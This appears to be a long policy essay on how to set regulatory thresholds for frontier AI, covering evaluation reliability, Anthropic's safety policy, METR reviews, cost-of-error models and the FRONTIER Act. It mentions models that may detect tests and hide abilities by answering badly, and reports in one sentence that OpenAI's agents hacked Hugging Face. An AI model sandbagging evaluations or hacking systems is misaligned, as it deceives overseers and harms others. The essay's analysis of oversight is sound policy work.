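All these thresholds depend on what a model can do, but "can" might mean once or every time. How reliable a model must be to pose a danger depends on the danger. If a model finds a working way into a computer network on only 5% of attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, and the attacker can see which attempt worked. So for hacking, occasional success is often enough. But if a model gets each step of a twenty-step laboratory procedure right 97% of the time, all twenty will be right only 54% of the time, and a novice following its instructions may not know which step failed. A model could therefore cross a hacking threshold with abilities that would be much too unreliable to cross a biological one. None of the thresholds in the table gives a required success rate.

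Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model usually does better if it can reason in steps before answering, or if testers keep the best of several answers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out these basic techniques, though it thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. A real attacker might use them, along with tools and software that the testers didn't think of. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this partly by requiring a fixed safety margin between a tested model and the threshold. The company dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large it should be.

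### When tests stop working

A test can also become too easy. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company's best task-based evaluations of AI research had saturated.

Saturation is a particular problem for a policy based on ruling out dangerous capabilities, because easy tests provide good evidence of safety until models start passing them, and then provide very little evidence either way. A model that fails simple virology questions probably can't guide somebody through making a virus, but one that passes may or may not be able to, because answering questions is much easier than getting a laboratory procedure to work. Anthropic ran into this problem with AI research. In February 2026 it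 judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that such decisions now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that noticed a test could behave better than usual or hide an ability by answering badly. Companies rely on low scores to rule out dangers, but low scores are easier to fake than high scores on new questions. Little evidence suggests that models are hiding dangerous abilities on a large scale, but a low score proves less when the model is more capable.

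### No gap in the scale

Combining many tests solves some of these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form, it assumes that:

share of a benchmark correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three from many models' results, so it can keep comparing models after any one test has saturated.

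The formula also shows why steady progress can look sudden. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.3. A model with a capability of 140 gets about 5%, one at 150 gets 50%, and one at 160 gets about 95%. Suppose the best score on the index rises steadily by 14 points a year. The leading models would then go from 5% to 95% on this benchmark in about 17 months. A regulator who looked only at the benchmark might think models had crossed some natural boundary.

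A legal line at a score of 150 or 160 would be no better justified than one at a nearby score. An overall score also doesn't measure what the companies' thresholds were designed to capture, because two models with the same score could know very different amounts about viruses.

A threshold based on the speed of progress still requires someone to pick a number, though it might seem more natural because a sudden acceleration puts a bend in the trend. Anthropic describes its AI research threshold as an attempt to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but somebody had to choose a factor of two instead of 1.8 or 3, and that choice led to the argument over 1.97.

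### Who decides?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share the assessment with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The company needs approval from the board and the trust only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are risky too.

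Anthropic also promises a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers "highly capable" models. But a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold, so the company decides whether its own judgment must be reviewed. The November announcement makes it unclear whether any model counts as highly capable, since the company met the threshold by expectation. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting reviews without being obliged to.

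METR has written several such reviews. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined what the August report said about the risk of models acting against their developer's wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

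These two judgments are compatible, just as a doctor can suspect that a patient is healthy and still think the tests were poor. But if the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that reason will stop applying as models improve, and Anthropic would then need much better evidence to reach the same conclusion.

METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some methodology after Anthropic commented. METR got far more access for the acceleration study in November, but according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions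 leave the public with METR's conclusion and only part of the basis for it.

### Judgment or moving the line?

The companies say judgment is unavoidable. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger precautions too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In 2025, it added that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, regardless of which tests support that argument.

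This is a good case against letting a single score decide everything. The US Supreme Court objected to Florida's IQ cut-off for much the same reason. If Anthropic had committed in 2023 to a particular set of virology questions, it might now be stuck with a test that every model passes.

Critics reply that letting a developer use its judgment also lets it move the line. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that OpenAI's 2025 revision downgraded or excluded important areas of risk. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite turned the more demanding precautions into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that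 if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world might end up less safe. That could well be true, but crossing a threshold now obliges Anthropic to do less than it once did.

Anthropic also changed its definition of the AI research threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this doubling would not count, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect an explosion. The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic narrowed the threshold when it was getting close to it.

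However, the events that followed suggest that companies won't always use definitions to avoid acting. Anthropic declared that it had met the narrowed threshold four months later, just before selling shares to the public, when the announcement could have been costly. OpenAI delayed its own training. Both could have claimed instead that the evidence was unclear.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence stays hidden behind opaque judgments. Her objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. Courts found workable meanings for "negligence" over centuries because judges published their reasons and other judges could criticise them, but a redacted forecast can't become a precedent in this way.

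The need for judgment also doesn't mean that the developer should be the one to exercise it. Somebody has to judge whether a driver's speed was reasonable, but the law doesn't leave that to the driver. Anthropic more or less agrees, and suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

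## How should a threshold be built for a property that comes in degrees?

The safety policies of the leading AI companies leave a lot to judgment, while a compute threshold leaves very little. When lawyers discuss how much a law should leave to judgment, they usually describe a choice between rules, such as a 65 mph limit, and standards, such as a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992) compares their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what they require each time. People are also more likely to follow a rule they can easily look up than to guess correctly how a judge will later apply a standard.

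Writing a rule is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per case. The two cost the same at 100 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Speeding comes up millions of times a year, so it makes sense to pay for setting a numerical speed limit.

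Frontier AI cases come up much less often than traffic cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American firms that build such systems. A legislature may also have to rewrite a numerical threshold every couple of years. On cost alone, standards look better suited to AI than to traffic. But judges usually interpret a standard after somebody has caused harm, which is tolerable for a car crash but much less so for a pandemic. A regulator can interpret the standard in advance, but that costs nearly as much as writing a rule.

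### When vagueness helps

Some philosophers of law think vague laws can be better than precise ones even when a precise law would be practical. Endicott (1997) argues in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that the law often fails to settle a case, so judges can't simply apply it and can't always treat like cases alike. Endicott thinks the rule of law is still attainable, because resolving such disputes is one of a judge's duties.

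Endicott has since argued that precision can be arbitrary too. For example, a legislature could replace the vague word "neglect" in a child neglect law with a ban on leaving a young child alone for more than thirty minutes. The new law would punish a parent whose baby slept safely alone for 31 minutes and excuse one who left a toddler beside a pond for 29. This is more seriously arbitrary than choosing a speed limit of 65 mph over 66, because the results conflict with the law's purpose. A compute threshold has the same fault if it covers a clumsy old model but misses a small one that is very good at hacking.

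Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, defends an Ohio law about driving at a "reasonable" speed, which came before the state's highest court in 1917. The law guides drivers by making them think about what speed is appropriate for the road and the weather. Waldron argues that this respects people's ability to reason as much as a numerical speed limit does. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, Waldron concedes that a driver's judgment may not match that of the officials who enforce the law.

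The argument works for "reasonable" but much less well for "superintelligent". Drivers know what they are supposed to be careful about, but a developer could think hard about whether a model is superintelligent without learning anything about how to make it safer. Vague terms are therefore more useful for describing what developers have to do than for deciding which developers have to do it. California's SB 53 roughly follows this division. Numbers determine which companies the law covers, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law's requirements as something companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

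### The case for a number

A clear law gives fair warning, limits selective enforcement, and is easier for higher courts to police. *Vagueness*, a reference entry on the American doctrine, points out that unclear laws hinder judges trying to control abuses. It is hard to show that an official misapplied a law if nobody can tell how to apply it correctly.

A numerical threshold also applies equally to all companies and leaves less room for bargaining. An official who decides whether a trillion-dollar company may release its main product will hear from the company's lawyers, its investors and probably the senators from its home state. They have much less to argue over if the official is only counting the arithmetic operations used in training.

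Lobbyists can still try to influence whoever sets the threshold. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 53's drafters raised the revenue threshold for large developers and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opposition. But this happened in a public legislature, and the resulting rules apply to every company.

### Putting a price on mistakes

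Suppose the legislature wants a number. It has to weigh the dangerous systems it would miss against the harmless ones it would burden:

total cost = (dangerous models missed × cost of a miss) + (harmless models caught × cost of the burden)

In an invented example, regulators test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The dangerous models score 70 on average and the harmless ones 50. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the groups overlap. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each burdened harmless model as 1.

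| Cut-off | Dangerous missed | Harmless caught | If a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 757 | 757 | 757 | 757 |
| 50 | 2 | 450 | 452 | 470 | **650** |
| 60 | 16 | 143 | 159 | **303** | 1,743 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | **70** | 520 | 5,020 |
| 80 | 84 | 1 | 85 | 841 | 8,401 |

The best of these cut-offs is 70 if missing a dangerous model is no worse than burdening a harmless one, 60 if it is ten times as bad, and 50 if it is a hundred times as bad.

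The same reasoning gives a rule for a single model. Let q be the chance that it is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and B the cost of burdening a harmless one. Covering the model is worthwhile when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × B, which means:

q > B / (B + M)

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as burdening a safe one, the regulator should cover any model with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. A heavier burden raises the threshold, so it should be higher when the penalty for building a covered model is prison than when the law only requires an audit.

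This seems to weaken the complaint that every line is arbitrary. In the middle case, a cut-off of 60 is better than 50 or 70. Moving it by one point changes the total cost by less than 2%, so legislators who can't justify the exact point lose little by getting it slightly wrong.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows the inputs. Two people could agree on how many models each cut-off would catch and miss, and still want cut-offs 20 points apart because they disagree about how bad a miss would be. Dividing models into dangerous and harmless is also a simplification, though a regulator could instead estimate how much harm each model would cause. A better test may help more than a better cut-off. Halving the spread of scores in each group would reduce the lowest total loss in the middle case from about 300 to about 43.

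The calculation also assumes that developers won't change their behaviour to get a lower score, which they will.

### Steps, filters and buffers

A hypothetical system, Model X, took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the American threshold of 10^26. It scores 58 on the test above, where the threshold is 60. Its developer has spent $900 million on AI over the last three years. Under a law with a single threshold for either compute or test score, the developer would have no duties for Model X, but would have all of them for an almost identical model just above the threshold.

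One remedy is to increase duties in steps as the score rises. On the invented numbers, a model that scores 58 has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify an audit if missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as auditing a safe one. If a short report costs a hundredth as much as an audit and prevents a tenth as much harm, it is justified at only a 1% chance of danger. The developer of Model X, which scores 58, should therefore have to file the report.

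The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, has three steps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the triggers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the duties:

| Developer | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents |
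| Large | also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | pay a licensed outside body for continuous assessment |

A company that spends slightly over $1 billion faces an audit but not the full set of requirements, so it has less to gain from staying below the threshold. Each tier still has a cutoff, though, and this bill's lowest one excludes Model X. The "large" tier also has a gap, because it requires revenue as well as spending. A lab with $5 billion of investors' money and nothing to sell would be in the bottom tier. Such a lab is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence announced when it was founded in 2024 that it wouldn't sell anything until it had built superintelligence.

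Another design uses an easy first test to decide which cases get a closer look. Doctors do this when they screen many people with a quick test and order a biopsy only for those with a worrying result. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) recommended this design to California, with training compute as the first test, followed by capability tests.

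A filter followed by a closer assessment can work much better than a single cut-off. Suppose the filter is the cut-off of 50 in the table, which misses 2 dangerous models and passes on 98 dangerous and 450 harmless ones. The closer assessment imposes a tenth of the full burden and classifies 95% of each group correctly. If its errors are unrelated to the filter's, the law misses about 7 dangerous models and burdens about 23 harmless ones. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the errors and assessments add up to about 148, compared with 303 for the best single cut-off.

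Model X would get a closer look under this filter, but not under one set at 10^26 operations. Developers can also game the second stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A regulator could respond by running the tests itself and keeping them secret, so that nobody can train a model to do well or badly on them. According to Enterprise DNA, a technology vendor, the benchmark criteria for government review of models under Executive Order 14409 are classified. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular model should have triggered a review.

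A buffer zone begins below the line and carries lighter duties. For example, US workplace rules limit airborne lead in general industry to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, but employers must start monitoring the air regularly at 30. If the AI test has a standard error of 2.5 points, a buffer from 55 to 60 would cover models up to two standard errors below the line. Model X would fall inside it, and its developer might have to retest it after every update. In *Hall v. Florida*, the US Supreme Court in effect created a similar zone just above the state's IQ cut-off.

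The buffer's lower edge is as arbitrary as the main line, and a developer can aim for 54 instead of 59. But an error at 55 leads only to a retest. The buffer also makes it harder for a model to cross the main line by surprise, unless the model gains more than five points between tests, which could easily happen in a single large training run.

### Lists of factors and official judgment

A regulator can also weigh several factors together, as people seem to do when they use prototypes. The EU's criteria for designating models work like this but have no set weights, so one official might give the most weight to Model X's modest compute and another to its score of 58.

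Banking regulators have shown that a list of factors can be quite precise. To decide which banks are important to the global financial system, they score each bank on size, links to other banks, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard its services would be to replace. Each category counts for a fifth of the score. A bank above a published cut-off must hold extra capital, and the amount rises in steps with its score. In effect, the regulators have fixed the weights and the cut-off in Hampton's formula, while leaving national supervisors some room for judgment.

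A weighted score handles uneven systems better than a single measure does, because a bank can qualify in many different ways. But publishing the formula shows banks how to lower their scores. Some have shrunk the relevant figures towards the end of the year, when regulators traditionally took the measurement. An AI developer could do the same by removing a tool or limiting the number of users just before an assessment. Regulators can make this harder by averaging the figures over the year. They could instead keep the weights secret or flexible, but companies would then lose much of the advance notice that a published formula provides.

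Designation gives the final decision to an agency or a panel. In 2014 a council of American regulators designated the insurer MetLife as a potential threat to the financial system. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation, partly because the council hadn't considered what it would cost the company. The same year, General Electric got its finance arm released from designation after selling much of it. The regulators could reasonably count General Electric's case as a success, since the finance arm had become less of a threat.

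An agency could designate Model X based on its test results, regardless of how much training it took. It could also consider the whole model rather than a single number. But companies can lobby the people who decide, or delay their decisions with lawsuits. Using outside experts, as the British draft ban does to decide which improvements are "material", doesn't remove the problem, because many of the best experts work for the companies or hope to. Lawfare discusses a proposal for a self-regulatory body with binding rules for all frontier developers, and lists industry capture among the main criticisms. To address this, it suggests designing the body's governance carefully and letting developers appeal to a government supervisor and then to a court.

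The FRONTIER Act limits official judgment in other ways. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections are sensible for such a drastic power. But the power covers only models above 10^26 operations, so the secretary couldn't use it on Model X even if the model proved extremely dangerous.

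### Changing the number and asking in advance

Arnold and Bernardo think updating may be the most important part of an AI law, because a law that isn't updated may soon stop covering what worried its drafters. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which the legislature writes a broad definition and an agency issues a more specific one that it can change.

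The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review its thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication, which would give developers time to plan. But the official could only raise the thresholds. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If developers learn to build today's most dangerous models with 9 × 10^25 operations, the official could document the problem but could not lower the threshold to cover those models.

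The sponsors may have wanted to ease a common fear among companies that the agency would keep extending its reach. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks argued that a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Arnold and Bernardo have a better solution than a threshold that can only rise. The law could allow changes in both directions but limit them to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. The agency could then lower the threshold to include Model X without regulating ordinary chatbots.

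Scheduled reviews also let lobbyists plan around a known date, and a developer planning to cross a threshold may wait if it expects the threshold to rise. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that a US government body develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities instead. That would avoid the problem of compute thresholds becoming outdated, but the regulator would depend on tests that models may soon pass too easily.

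Advance rulings help with the uncertainty that remains. For a fee, the US Internal Revenue Service will tell a taxpayer how it would tax a planned transaction. The ruling binds the agency only if the taxpayer described the facts accurately, so a taxpayer who leaves out a relevant detail may be unable to rely on it.

An AI developer can't fully describe a model it hasn't trained yet, so a ruling on Model X before training would have to be conditional. The agency might promise to treat the model as not covered if it scores below 60 on a particular test with particular tools. The developer would still be taking a risk, but it would know which test mattered and what score it had to stay below. The tax agency also publishes its rulings with the names removed. If an AI regulator did the same, other developers could learn how it treats borderline models. However, an agency with few experts might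 struggle to answer requests quickly.

### Should the law look at the company instead?

All these designs require somebody to judge a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead apply mainly to large AI developers. Their sample trigger covers any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law often regulates according to size and other features of the firm. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug already on the market doesn't usually become riskier through something its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's own processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, because models keep changing and much of the danger comes from how the company operates. For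 example, a spy could steal an important algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the security systems. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone.

Regulating companies instead of models also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, officials must decide whether an update is big enough to require new disclosures. A company-based law can require regular reports on what the company has discovered in any of its systems, however it divides them into models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise suggests regulating developers or "model families", since two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning.

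The sample trigger still uses some vague language about intelligence. It defines the relevant research as work meant to produce models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The vagueness does little harm, because the phrase is only used to separate general AI from narrow tools such as software that sorts photographs, and a company spending billions on a chatbot will rarely be a borderline case.

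Companies could try to avoid the trigger by splitting their spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers such tricks would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of companies under common control and counts it however they record it in their accounts. A developer might still argue that it had paid nothing for computing power that an outside investor supplied directly.

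The more serious objection is that dangerous models can come from companies that don't spend much. Model X's developer spends about $300 million a year, so the sample trigger would not cover it, whatever Model X can do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If companies can copy frontier models this way, they can get some of the capability without paying for the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers will need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

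Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, at least for now, combined with other measures. They argue that the special challenges of advanced models come from the models themselves and not from the companies that make them, which vary widely. This seems right for help with biological weapons, since instructions for making a virus are equally dangerous whoever trained the model. The argument seems weaker for theft and sabotage. A legislature worried about all of these risks could reasonably use some triggers based on the model and others based on the company.

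Several American laws and bills already combine measures in their thresholds. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adds spending. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety legislation, much of which the FRONTIER Act would replace. The bill went to two House committees in July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, wanted to add rules on containing models.

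The FRONTIER Act follows Ball and Ramakrishnan less closely than its spending tiers suggest. A company's spending matters only if it has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. Even then, its safety framework only has to cover its frontier models, so if one of the largest developers had built Model X, it could leave the model out. Requiring the framework to cover every model a large developer builds would close this gap, and nobody would have to decide how intelligent Model X is.
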